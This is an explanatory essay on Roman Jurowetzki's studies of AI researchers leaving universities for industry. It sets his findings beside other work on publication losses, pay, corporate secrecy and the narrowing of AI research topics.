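# Roman Jurowetzki on the consequences of AI researchers moving from universities to industry

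## Who leaves universities for industry, and what public research loses

Roman Jurowetzki is an innovation economist at Aalborg University Business School in Denmark. He and several co-authors have published two studies of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who leave universities for companies. They argue that these departures weaken public research (research in universities and government institutes) and could narrow the benefits society gets from AI.

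The departures became a public issue in the 2010s. In 2012, a system that used deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, won a major image-recognition contest, and technology companies began hiring the professors who understood the method. Geoffrey Hinton went to Google and Yann LeCun to Facebook. People began calling this a brain drain, a term that had mostly referred to the emigration of skilled workers.

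Aalborg University lists Jurowetzki as associate professor of innovation studies and applied data science. Since his doctoral work in 2012, he has used text-analysis software to study how new technologies emerge. Since 2021 he has led AI Denmark at the university, a project that helps small and medium-sized Danish firms benefit from AI. Part of his job is therefore to bring AI knowledge from a university into companies.

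*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, a 2021 preprint, measured the flow of AI researchers from universities to industry and tried to explain it. Jurowetzki and Daniel Hain wrote it at Aalborg with Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos of Nesta, a British innovation foundation. By privatisation they mean the shift of AI researchers and their knowledge from public research into companies. In 2025, Jurowetzki and Hain returned to the subject with a different database and two new co-authors, Wirtz and Bianchini, in a short journal article, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*.

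### Careers rebuilt from bylines

No public register records where AI researchers work, so the 2021 team reconstructed their careers from the affiliations listed on their papers. They used Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly papers that Microsoft has since closed. According to the project's code repository, Nesta's *The Privatization of AI Research*, they collected every paper labelled machine learning, deep learning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), for a total of 786,118 papers from 2000 to 2020.

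They then classed each researcher's main affiliation in each year as academic or corporate. A change of main affiliation from a university or public institute to a company is a transition, and someone who starts in academia and makes a transition is a switcher. The team kept only researchers they could observe for at least five years, which left 60,701. Of these, 54,113 stayed in academia throughout, 1,837 were in industry throughout, and 4,751 switched. Roughly 8% of those who began in academia moved to a company at some point in two decades.

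The flow of researchers from academia to companies grew over the period. Some came back, but fewer than left, and the net flow to industry also grew. The best-known universities were a large source. When researchers left one of the top five, 25% of the moves were to a company. Google was the main destination.

Jurowetzki and colleagues also report two facts that fit poorly with the word "privatisation". Moves between universities remained the most common kind throughout, and companies were far from dominant in the number of papers. By 2020, the direction of moves had changed only among a minority of researchers, and the authors' case depends more on who those researchers were than on how many there were.

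The 8% is probably too low, because a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing never lists the company on a paper. In data of this sort, that person looks the same as someone who retired. The undercount is worst for companies that let their staff publish nothing, which are also the authors' greatest worry because they take their researchers' knowledge out of public view altogether. The five-year rule also excludes people such as a doctoral student who publishes for three years and then takes a job at a secretive firm.

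That last group is large. The commentary *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 40.9% of new AI PhDs in the United States went to industry in 2011 and 41.6% to academia. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20.0% to academia. Much of the movement therefore happens too early in a research career to show up as a transition.

The method can also make the opposite error. Some professors take a company post but keep a part-time chair. If most of such a professor's papers in a given year carry the company's name, the method records a departure, although the professor may still be supervising students.

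### Pushed or pulled

Jurowetzki and colleagues propose three causes for researchers' moves from universities to industry. The first is researcher push, in which scientists seek out companies for what they offer, including higher pay. The second is technology push, in which people who work on deep learning move to companies because those companies have the large datasets and computing power it needs. The third is industry pull, in which companies pick out particular researchers and recruit them.

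To test these ideas the authors fitted a survival model, a method best known from medical statistics, where it estimates how long patients live after a treatment. Here the event is a transition. For each researcher still in academia the model estimates a hazard, which is roughly the chance of leaving for a company in a given year. People who never leave count as well, because each year in which they could have gone and stayed put is information. The model has this form:

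hazard = baseline hazard × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a trait of the researcher, such as working on deep learning, and each b is a coefficient that the model estimates. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the hazard ratio. If two researchers differ by one unit in that trait and in nothing else the model measures, the hazard ratio is how many times as likely the one with the higher value is to make a transition in a given year.

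On its own, deep learning has a coefficient of 0.568, a hazard ratio of about 1.76 (e^0.568), so a deep-learning researcher was 76% more likely to leave in any year than a colleague in another part of the field. Adding citations and the other variables lowers the coefficient to 0.177, a hazard ratio of about 1.19. Most of the apparent effect of the technique came from other things deep-learning researchers had in common, above all that other scientists cited them a lot, so the support for technology push is weaker than it first appears.

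This does not rule out technology push. After 2012, deep learning was a good way to become highly cited. If deep learning brought researchers citations and those citations attracted recruiters, a model that holds citations constant leaves out part of deep learning's effect. The 1.19 is the effect of deep learning apart from the citations it brought, and the true figure for technology push plausibly lies between the two estimates.

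With the other controls included, doubling a researcher's cumulative citations raises the hazard of leaving for industry by about 31%. The increases multiply, so a researcher with ten times the citations of an otherwise similar colleague would be about two and a half times as likely to leave in a given year.

More surprisingly, researchers who already write papers with company scientists are less likely to move to industry in the model, even though they have the contacts and know the work. Collaboration may replace the move, since a professor who can already use a company's data and machines through a joint project has less reason to resign. If so, the older pattern of cooperation between universities and firms slows the loss of researchers to industry. Companies may also see no need to hire people whose help they already have.

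Seniority has a negative coefficient, about −13.4. The sign agrees with the later study, in which younger researchers leave more often. Only the sign is useful, because the size is implausible as the effect of one more year in the profession and probably reflects the scale on which the authors measured seniority.

Jurowetzki and his co-authors take the importance of citations as evidence that industry draws researchers away, reasoning that companies choose the people whose work has been most influential. More recently, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, find that having a paper accepted at an AI conference raises the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points, which also suggests that companies respond to public signs of quality.

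Still, researchers can see their citation counts as easily as recruiters can, and someone with a famous paper can look for industry jobs and will find more of them available. Pull and push would then look the same in the data. Separating them would require knowing what each side offered and what it would have accepted, but the 2021 study has no salary data, a gap the authors acknowledge. Industry pay can be very high. Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's, received more than $1.9 million from OpenAI in 2016. By 2025 Meta had reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in their *Nature* article *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*. They also cite studies in which research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable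 jobs that forbid it. So researchers do weigh pay against other things, such as the freedom to publish, and a model without pay data cannot show how.

### The young and highly cited

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) uses OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers. It reports a marked movement of leading researchers into industry over the preceding decade, particularly to the major technology firms. Researchers who are young, highly cited and at leading institutions are the most likely to leave. It is reassuring that these results match the main findings of 2021, which came from a different database, but both databases rely on the affiliations printed on papers and so share the same blind spots.

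Accounts of the dataset's size differ. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), cataloguing research in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, put it at 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021. Sanders and Schneier describe a model based on nearly seven million papers. The larger number may be a count from before filtering. On either figure, the article covers at least twice as many papers as its predecessor.

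Sanders and Schneier brought one of the article's results to a wide audience. They compare two kinds of researcher, a very highly cited one about five years into a career and a ten-year veteran with average citations. The first was 100 times as likely as the second to leave for a company in the next year.

The hundredfold difference is between groups that differ in both career age and citations, one of them extreme and the other ordinary. Citations alone could hardly produce it on the 2021 estimates. At 31% per doubling, a hazard ratio of 100 takes about 17 doublings, so one researcher would need some 130,000 times the citations of another. Either career age accounts for most of the difference in the newer model, or the hazard rises far more steeply with citations near the very top than the older model allowed for.

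The ratio also does not show how many people leave. Suppose, for illustration, that the average ten-year veteran has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving to a company next year. The young star's chance would then be 1 in 10. That rate of loss would be serious if it continued for several years, but nine out of ten such people would still be at their university after one year.

### From departures to a hollowed-out public sector

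From these findings, Jurowetzki and colleagues make the larger claim that the departures hollow out public research. They argue, roughly, that the people who leave are disproportionately the ones whose work other scientists use most. Much of what they know never gets into papers, because it consists of judgement and technique that others learn by working alongside them. When they go, the university loses their future research, teaching and mentoring, so the next cohort of researchers is weaker than it would have been. Losing a few thousand people out of sixty thousand could therefore do damage out of proportion to their number.

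The first step is well supported. The authors' own data cannot test the teaching step, because papers contain little information about who trained whom. The best evidence for that step comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), by the finance scholars Gofman and Jin. They searched LinkedIn profiles for AI professors who left North American universities, wholly or in part, between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 149 took company jobs and 62 founded start-ups. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018.

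They then compared the share of each university's AI professors who left with the number of its later graduates who founded AI companies. They allowed for lasting differences between universities and for changes common to all of them in a given year. Where departures of tenured professors were higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), about 5% fewer graduates became AI founders. Those who did raised about 20% less early funding, a reduction of $1.66 million at the sample average. Departures of untenured staff made no measurable difference.

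The damage came mainly from professors who had left four to six years before the students graduated, in many cases before those students had arrived. Students who overlapped with a departing professor did better, presumably because they had learned something from the professor first. The losses were also greater when the professor worked on deep learning, and at universities with a top-ten computer science department. These patterns fit the explanation that students lost knowledge that professors pass on in person.

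Gofman and Jin checked several rival explanations. A university in general decline should produce fewer software start-ups of every sort, but departures of AI professors had no effect on start-ups outside AI. If professors were taking their best students with them, the effect should have been largest soon after they left, and it was not. The strongest applicants did not go elsewhere either, since the number of new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships did not fall after departures.

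That last result strengthens the case that students lose something in the teaching, because the students were as good as before. It also weakens the more pessimistic accounts of hollowing out, in which a department that loses its leading researchers can no longer attract talent. But the outcome studied is the founding of companies, not the health of public research, and a university could produce fewer entrepreneurs and just as many good scientists. The numbers are also small, since the average university in the sample graduated fewer than one AI founder a year.

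The same authors also measure the loss more directly, using citations. At universities that had at least one departure, the professors who left between 2005 and 2011 accounted for around 5% of all citations to the university's AI professors in the sample. For those who left in 2018, the share was almost 19%. Not every departure was complete, since 70 of the 211 professors who left kept a university affiliation.

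In *The AI brain drain*, a column for the University of Rochester's business school, Gofman (2021) reports follow-up work in which part-time arrangements did more harm to students' start-ups than complete departures. A part-time professor has less time for students but still occupies the post, so the university cannot hire a full-time successor. The most prominent professors are also the most likely to get such an arrangement, which may account for some of the difference.

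Gofman found no measurable effect on AI start-ups when a university replaced a departing researcher with someone of similar credentials. The harm was greater when the replacement came from a lower-ranked institution or lacked tenure. The column gives no figures for this result, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none. If taken at face value, the result makes the hollowing-out argument depend less on how many people leave than on whether universities can replace them with equals. A rich department can often do so by hiring from a poorer one, but this passes the vacancy on to less wealthy departments, and a study that compares universities one at a time will miss where it ends up.

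Counts of transitions are similarly limited because they include researchers who leave academia for industry and the smaller number who return, but not those who newly enter it each year. A sector can lose 8% of its people to companies over two decades and still grow if enough others join. Showing that public research has been hollowed out would require tracking how many able researchers it has over time, which neither of Jurowetzki's studies was designed to do.

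According to *The New Gravity* (2026), an article on AI in medicine, academia was still the leading source of highly cited AI research in 2025, even though companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models that year. Universities employ far more AI researchers than companies do, so they could keep that lead for a long time while losing many of their best researchers. Still, the lead is rough evidence that public research has not already lost most of its talent.

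## What researchers publish after they move

Researchers who join a company may keep publishing, and other scientists can then still use their work. Whether their departure from universities also privatises knowledge therefore depends on what they publish afterwards. In 2021, Jurowetzki and his co-authors used citations to study this question.

### A lead that shrinks

Companies recruit researchers who are already highly cited, so Jurowetzki and colleagues compared switchers with similar researchers who stayed. They used the difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in switchers' results after the move with the change in the other group's results over the same years. They tracked citation rank, a researcher's position in a year's ranking by citations received, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and averaged it over three years to smooth out jumps.

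They began by pairing each switcher with a stayer, a researcher who had only ever listed academic affiliations. Both members of a pair had the same field and gender, similar average numbers of papers and citations per year, and the same number of years in the data. Stayers have no moving date, so the authors assigned them artificial ones. If a switcher left in the sixth year of the record, the matched stayer's artificial move is also in the sixth year.

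The last step is to subtract the matched stayer's change from the switcher's. Suppose a switcher's citation rank rises from 0.50 before the move to 0.60 after it, while the matched stayer's rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The estimated effect of moving is then 0.10 minus 0.02, or 0.08.

Averaged over all the years after the move, the actual effect is 0.050, or about five places in a ranking of a hundred people. When the authors let the effect vary with time, they found a larger gain that wears off:

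gain in citation rank = 0.080 − 0.007 × years since the move

The gain falls to 0.045 after five years and disappears after about 11 (0.080 ÷ 0.007), though the authors say approximately ten. Because switchers ranked 0.016 below their matches before the move, they rank above them for only about nine years. With extra controls for co-author networks, the gain lasts about 13 years.

The authors describe this in their abstract as a decline in impact, but their coefficients suggest "stagnation", the word they use in their discussion. Other things being equal, stayers' impact rises by 0.008 a year after their artificial move and switchers' by 0.001, while each extra year of seniority lowers both by 0.002. Switchers' impact therefore stays roughly flat while their university colleagues catch up.

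### Does this amount to privatised knowledge?

The authors conclude that the pattern points to a "privatisation of AI knowledge", compared with what would have happened if the same researchers had stayed in academia. This is a strong conclusion to draw from these numbers. For around a decade after the move, the model puts switchers ahead of where they would have been at a university. Citations also measure how much others use public work, so a high citation rank is evidence that knowledge is still becoming public.

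The authors' reading is more plausible over a whole career. If the gain kept falling by 0.007 a year, the later deficit would cancel the earlier advantage after about 23 years, and someone who moved at 30 would still have many working years left. But the data cover only 21 years, and most switchers had probably spent well under ten years in a company by the end of them, because the flow to industry grew over the period. The point where the gain becomes a deficit is therefore largely extrapolated, and the lifetime loss is entirely extrapolated.

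Jurowetzki and colleagues offer two explanations for the fading gain. Company priorities may push researchers towards specialised development work that matters less to outsiders. They compare this to large firms that buy start-ups and then exploit the acquired technology instead of exploring new ideas. Alternatively, researchers may burn out in industry and become less productive. Citation data cannot distinguish between the first explanation, which would support the argument about privatisation, and the second, which would concern working conditions.

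Companies tend to hire researchers after a run of success, and such runs end, so some of the later decline could have happened anywhere. This hiring pattern could also inflate the initial gain, because a researcher whose citations were rising would probably have kept gaining them for a while at a university. The authors matched researchers on their average citations, which can be the same whether citations are rising or falling, so the matching may not correct for either effect.

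Another problem is that the authors do not say whether the averages cover only the years before the move. If they cover the whole career, the authors partly matched people on the outcome they were trying to explain. When a switcher and a non-switcher have the same career average, a switcher who does better after the move must have done worse before it. Switchers did rank slightly lower beforehand, which is what this flaw would produce, although it could have other causes.

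Finally, the comparison leaves out researchers who stopped publishing when they joined a company, and they are the clearest cases of privatised knowledge.

### Less novel work

The 2021 paper suggested comparing what researchers write before and after joining a company. Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini did part of this in their 2025 article and found that researchers' work becomes less novel and has less impact after the move.

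Novelty here is a score for how unusual a paper's combination of earlier work is. Such scores generally come from reference lists. A paper scores high if it cites two lines of research that earlier papers rarely cited together, and low if it cites the same work as the rest of its subfield. Disruption, a related score, depends on how later papers cite a paper. It is high when they cite the paper without citing the work it drew on, and low when they cite both.

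Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues that had a similar result on novelty. It found that academic AI researchers were more likely to produce novel work, while industry researchers' papers had more impact. But the two groups may have differed from the start. The 2025 article studies people who moved, so it is more informative about the effect of moving.

Good work can have a low novelty score. A company team that spends five years improving one kind of system will cite much the same literature in each paper, however good the system becomes. In 2021, Jurowetzki and colleagues noted that most of the recent breakthroughs in language processing had come from industrial labs. But they feared that leaner approaches were going unexplored, and a drop in novelty is relevant evidence for that concern.

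The result on impact is harder to reconcile with the 2021 study, which found that the average effect of moving was positive. One possible reason is that the 2021 measure ranks people by the citations they receive in a year, which can include citations to papers they wrote at a university. A researcher's old papers could keep that rank high even if the new ones were cited less, and a measure based only on new papers would show the fall sooner. The two studies also use different databases.

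Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who moved to top technology firms became about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any work that others cited, but more likely to produce AI papers in the top tenth by citations. Whether impact rises or falls after a move can therefore depend on how it is measured. The pattern fits a suggestion in the 2021 study that company researchers may write up only the results they think worth the effort. In that study, industry researchers published less than academics but received about twice as many citations per paper.

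### Following people who stop publishing

Publication data don't show where researchers work after they stop publishing. The best way to fill this gap is to use a source other than their papers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) did this for the United States in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked people who had published AI papers to confidential job records at the US Census Bureau, which cover more than 95% of private-sector employment. The linked records showed the employers and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who had stopped publishing.

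Academics far outnumber company researchers in the bylines that Jurowetzki and his co-authors used, but in the American job records, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Departures were also more common than bylines suggest. By the early 2020s, about 3.4% of academic AI researchers were leaving for industry each year. At that rate, the total would pass 8% in less than three years, while the 2021 study found 8% over two decades.

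Some of this gap comes from different definitions. Akcigit and his co-authors count any job outside colleges and universities as industry, including jobs in hospitals, and they count anyone with at least one paper as a researcher. Their data includes students who publish once and become software engineers, while Jurowetzki's five-year rule would usually exclude them.

Akcigit and colleagues measured the effect of moving to industry by comparing researchers who made that move with researchers who moved from one university to another. Both groups had shown that they were willing to change jobs, whereas researchers who stayed put might differ in that respect. The study covered moves between 2004 and 2018 and compared people of the same age and field in the same years. The two groups' output showed no sign of diverging before the move.

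Three years after the move, researchers who had gone to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if they had followed the path of the university movers. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower, a drop of about a third. This implies that about six in ten were still publishing, down from around nine in ten before the move.

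Their patents rose by 530%. The percentage is so large partly because few of them had patented before. The chance of patenting in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, which means many more people stopped publishing than started patenting.

These results are much better evidence of privatisation than the 2021 citation ranks. Anyone can read a patent, but its purpose is to control who may use the invention. Neither count includes work that was never published or patented. Some of the lost papers may have been about research that a company kept secret, and others about research that never happened because the person took a job in product development. The public gets fewer papers in both cases, but only secret research gives a company scientific findings that others lack.

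The job records also include the pay data that the 2021 study lacked. Moving to industry raised AI researchers' earnings by 63% relative to moving between universities, compared with 23% for scientists in general. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million in 2021, against $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in academia (both in 2015 dollars). These differences make it more plausible that companies bid for particular people, as Jurowetzki and his co-authors argued, though high pay also gives researchers a reason to seek industry jobs themselves.

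### A thousand missing papers

Miserocchi and her co-authors estimated how much less researchers publish after moving to large technology firms. They matched authors at 89 computer science conferences with their online professional profiles, which gave them career histories for about 150,000 people. They then compared researchers whose first observed move was to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with researchers whose first move was to a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent professorship. They followed both groups from five years before the move to five years after. By the fifth year after the move, those at the firms were publishing 57% fewer papers a year relative to the tenure-track group. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other parts of computer science.

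From this they calculate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer other computer science papers are published each year because researchers choose top firms over academic posts. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 1,206 in 2014. The missing AI papers would equal about 9% of that 2024 total. They would make up a smaller share of the whole field, because Miserocchi and her co-authors count papers at 24 AI conferences.

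They treat the figure with caution because future recruits to the top firms were already increasing their AI output faster than the tenure-track group before the move. The estimate is too high if the recruits were publishing hard to attract an offer, since some slowdown would have followed anyway, and too low if they would have kept up the pace at a university.

The number may be too high for two other reasons. Most AI papers have several authors, and the rest may write the paper without the person who left. The calculation also assumes that each recruit would otherwise hold an academic post, but universities have a limited number of posts. When a researcher turns one down, somebody else usually takes it and publishes too. The net loss is then the difference between the two researchers' output, which could be large for a star and close to nothing for an average candidate.

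Even so, it is impressive that both 2026 studies find that publication falls by more than half. They use different data, government job records in one and self-written profiles in the other, and one covers every kind of employer outside universities while the other covers six firms. Jurowetzki's citation ranks did not show a drop this large, because a few highly cited papers can keep a researcher near the top of a ranking.

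### Keeping a foot in both places

Researchers can sometimes work with industry without leaving their university. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Daniel Yue, *I, Google*, to say that professors who collaborate with industry may continue to produce high-quality research. If so, collaboration could give the public some of what companies can offer, such as data and computing power, without the loss of papers that follows a full departure.

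This is a real counterweight, but a limited one. Akcigit and colleagues find that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in earlier years. The true share is higher because their records miss most consulting work, but the arrangement is still far from typical. Gofman found that it also harms students' start-ups, an effect that publication counts don't measure.

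### Companies that barely publish

How much the public loses when a researcher moves also depends on the company. In July 2026, the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues posted an analysis of all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that had existed since 1998. They looked for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role. According to a report in *Science* quoted in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*, more than half of the companies had never produced one. Together, the unicorns accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025.

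OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in the data, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers that met the test.

The analysis leaves out Google, Microsoft and Facebook, the largest recruiters in the 2021 study, because they are not private start-ups. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now use to announce their results. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) for others to check its work and build on it. By that standard, some companies that publish few papers are fairly open. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, for example, has released the weights of its Kimi K3 model.

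However, Nur Ahmed, who studies AI research at the University of Arkansas, points out that AI companies often gain little commercially from disclosing their research, whereas drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and patented parts of it, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla doubts that anyone pays Google for it. If patents protect AI ideas this poorly, secrecy would protect them better, so the rise in patenting that Akcigit and colleagues found may understate how much companies keep to themselves.

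Companies have also become more secretive since most of these researchers moved. For a decade, technology firms recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. The 2021 study's data end in 2020, and the moves that Akcigit and colleagues analysed end in 2018. The 65% drop in papers that they found therefore comes from a period when companies still promised researchers they could publish, and the drop could well be larger for someone who moves today.

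## Concentration in a few firms and the direction of AI research

Google hired more of the departing researchers in the 2021 study than any other company, and Miserocchi and colleagues describe a major shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Jurowetzki and his co-authors think this concentration could change which questions and techniques AI researchers pursue.

Their argument starts from technology push, in which deep-learning researchers follow data and computing power into large firms. The firms release software tools and trained models that much of the field adopts, so the easiest way to make progress is to improve the methods that suit those tools. Such improvements usually need still more data and computing power, which favours the firms that already have the most. Sanders and Schneier report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion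 on building AI in 2025 and are expected to spend $650 billion in 2026.

Jurowetzki and colleagues' data show that researchers moved to companies and that those working on deep learning were somewhat more likely to do so, but they rely on other literature for the claims about computing power and shared tools. They also compared the fields in which universities and companies publish, and found that universities had caught up in deep learning. This could be because companies set the direction and universities followed, or because deep learning was simply the best method available and academics needed a few years to take it up.

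### Why companies do basic research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, offer several explanations for why companies pay for basic research and publish it where competitors can read it. Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos also co-wrote the 2021 study. A firm with huge private datasets and its own data centres can profit from a published technique in ways that most readers cannot. Publishing also attracts researchers who want recognition from other scientists. The technology giants mostly dominated neighbouring markets, not the same one, so they lost little by giving away results. And when a firm releases its code, other people adopt its techniques. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, adds that close relations with universities help companies keep up with new knowledge.

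Some of these reasons are weaker now. The leading firms compete directly to sell language models, and several have told their staff to publish less. If they also release fewer tools, academics will have fewer resources for their research, and the firms will have less influence over what academics work on.

Shaolong Wu of Harvard Business School and Zefan Qian of Georgetown argue that dominant firms sometimes recruit top AI researchers to keep them away from rivals, even if the firms have little for them to do. The International Center for Law & Economics is sceptical in *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, citing the economist Ronald Coase's complaint that economists blame monopoly for any business practice they do not understand. Publication data cannot settle the matter, because a researcher who stops publishing may be idle or busy with a product.

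### How a field gets stuck with one technique

Economists have long studied how an early lead can entrench a technology even when a better one exists. Klinger and his co-authors give the example of the petrol car, which beat steam and electric cars long before anyone considered its harm to the climate. Luck can matter too. Researchers had worked out many of the key ideas in deep learning by the 1980s, but could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when graphics chips designed for video games turned out to suit the calculations.

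Individual incentives make it harder to switch technologies. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining an alternative. Society benefits from having the alternative in reserve, but the researcher who maintains it gets only a small part of that benefit, so too few researchers choose to maintain it.

Before he turned to AI, Jurowetzki studied a similar problem in publicly funded research on smart electricity grids in Denmark. In theory, such funding protects new technologies from market pressure. *Incremental by Design?* (Hain and Jurowetzki, 2017) mapped which organisations led projects and which partners they chose, then modelled how this network changed. Established energy companies became increasingly dominant, and Hain and Jurowetzki worried that these companies would steer research towards incremental improvements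 that suited the existing energy system. But they measured the companies' position in the network, not how incremental the resulting technology was. The 2021 study of AI has much the same gap, because it tracks people and citations and contains little information on the content of the research.

### What the authors fear

The most direct danger is that techniques that need less data could go unexplored, as could uses of AI that would help people without making much money. Klinger and his co-authors point out that advertising has plenty of data for deep learning, while education has much less. Doctors may need to know how a system reached its answer, which is often unclear with deep learning. Nur Ahmed told MIT Sloan that the benchmarks companies choose increasingly shape the research agenda, so young researchers may follow industry's lead instead of thinking about problems differently. *The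 private sector is hoarding AI researchers* repeats the concern that commercial interests will sideline exploratory science.

A neglected idea can prove important much later. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, had few practical uses for decades and then became the basis of deep learning.

Jurowetzki and colleagues also fear that commercial pressure will distort research on ethics. Their example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. It argued, among other things, that the focus on these models drew effort away from approaches that need fewer resources. Google opposed the paper's publication. Gebru said the company had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her colleague Margaret Mitchell lost her job soon afterwards.

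The case shows that a company can object to research that criticises its products, but not how often this happens. The paper was published in 2021 anyway and became very well known, but there is no public record when an employee quietly drops an unwelcome project. University researchers are not necessarily independent either. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a count in which 59% of papers on ethics and society in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such ties do not prove that anyone changed their conclusions, but they make public and corporate research harder to separate than affiliations suggest.

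Jurowetzki and his co-authors also worry about regulators. Governments need experts who can assess a company's systems and don't depend on that company for income. If most of those experts work for a few firms, officials have to rely on what the firms tell them. The 2021 study does not measure regulators' expertise, so this concern is an inference from researchers' moves to industry.

A regulator could hire excellent researchers and still be unable to check an AI company's claims. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies control the records of how people use their models, the reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. University partners often get limited access and need the company's approval to publish. Keeping more scientists in public research would therefore solve only part of the problem.

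### What companies and universities study

Klinger and his co-authors tested whether companies study a narrower range of subjects. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review. They then used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, to identify 557 usable topics, such as medical imaging and online advertising.

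They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is high when papers spread evenly across topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from each other but ignores how many papers each one has, so a few eccentric papers can keep it high. The Rao-Stirling measure takes account of both. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, and then adds up the results:

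diversity = sum of (share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B)

Suppose a field has only two topics, and the distance between them is 0.8. If each has half the papers, the diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.072.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. So the field became broader when deep learning arrived, and the evidence for narrowing is mostly that diversity stopped rising. Both measures are also based on proportions, and about 60% of the AI papers appeared after 2018, so a topic could lose share and still have more people working on it than ever.

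The evidence that companies have narrower interests is stronger. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure than papers without them. Companies published relatively more on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware for deep learning. Papers without company authors were relatively more often about medical scans, patient care, epidemics, and law and ethics. This is close to what Jurowetzki and colleagues feared. One exception is self-driving vehicles, which were relatively more common in academic research despite their commercial appeal.

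The difference is less clear for individual organisations. The authors compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions, allowing for how many papers each published. The gap between companies and the rest exceeded twice its standard error, a common test of statistical significance, in only two of the nine basic versions of this comparison. Nine more versions gave each organisation its own baseline, which absorbs any lasting difference between a company and a university, so the company effect in those versions is hard to interpret.

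MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, while smaller universities in other countries tended to be broader. The margins of error are wide, but if the pattern is real, the brain drain to industry may remove less variety from public research than the number of departures suggests, because the researchers who leave come disproportionately from leading institutions.

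Companies could still narrow the field by influencing what other researchers work on. Papers with a company author received about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. After allowing for topic, year and collaboration size, the company papers received about 2.1 times as many citations as the others. But a citation does not show that a paper changed what the citing scientist worked on, and Klinger and his co-authors leave that question open.

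Houssard studied teams that combine academics and company researchers, using about 9,000 papers with published code. Academic papers covered more varied topics in all four fields studied. Papers with a company author combined topics in more conventional ways, and the mixed teams resembled company teams. Houssard concludes that even one company author can align a project with industry's interests. However, academics who already share those interests are probably the most likely to find a company partner, and comparing finished papers cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

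More recently, Strauss and colleagues compared five leading AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. By their counts, these made up about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety research focused on work they could do before releasing a model, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. By the end of the period, only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias.

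Neither group did much research on what happens after release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers covered subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. If commercial pressure were the main reason, academics should have covered these subjects much more often than companies did. A lack of data on real users probably held academics back. The sample also includes all four of the American universities whose research Klinger and his co-authors found to be narrow, and a wider range of universities might have differed more from the companies.

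### The case for industry research

Many of the most important advances in AI came from company laboratories. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) mentions Microsoft's ResNet, a very deep network for recognising images, and Google's transformer. In the paper's data on leading language and vision models, 25 models from 2022 came from industry teams and two from academic teams.

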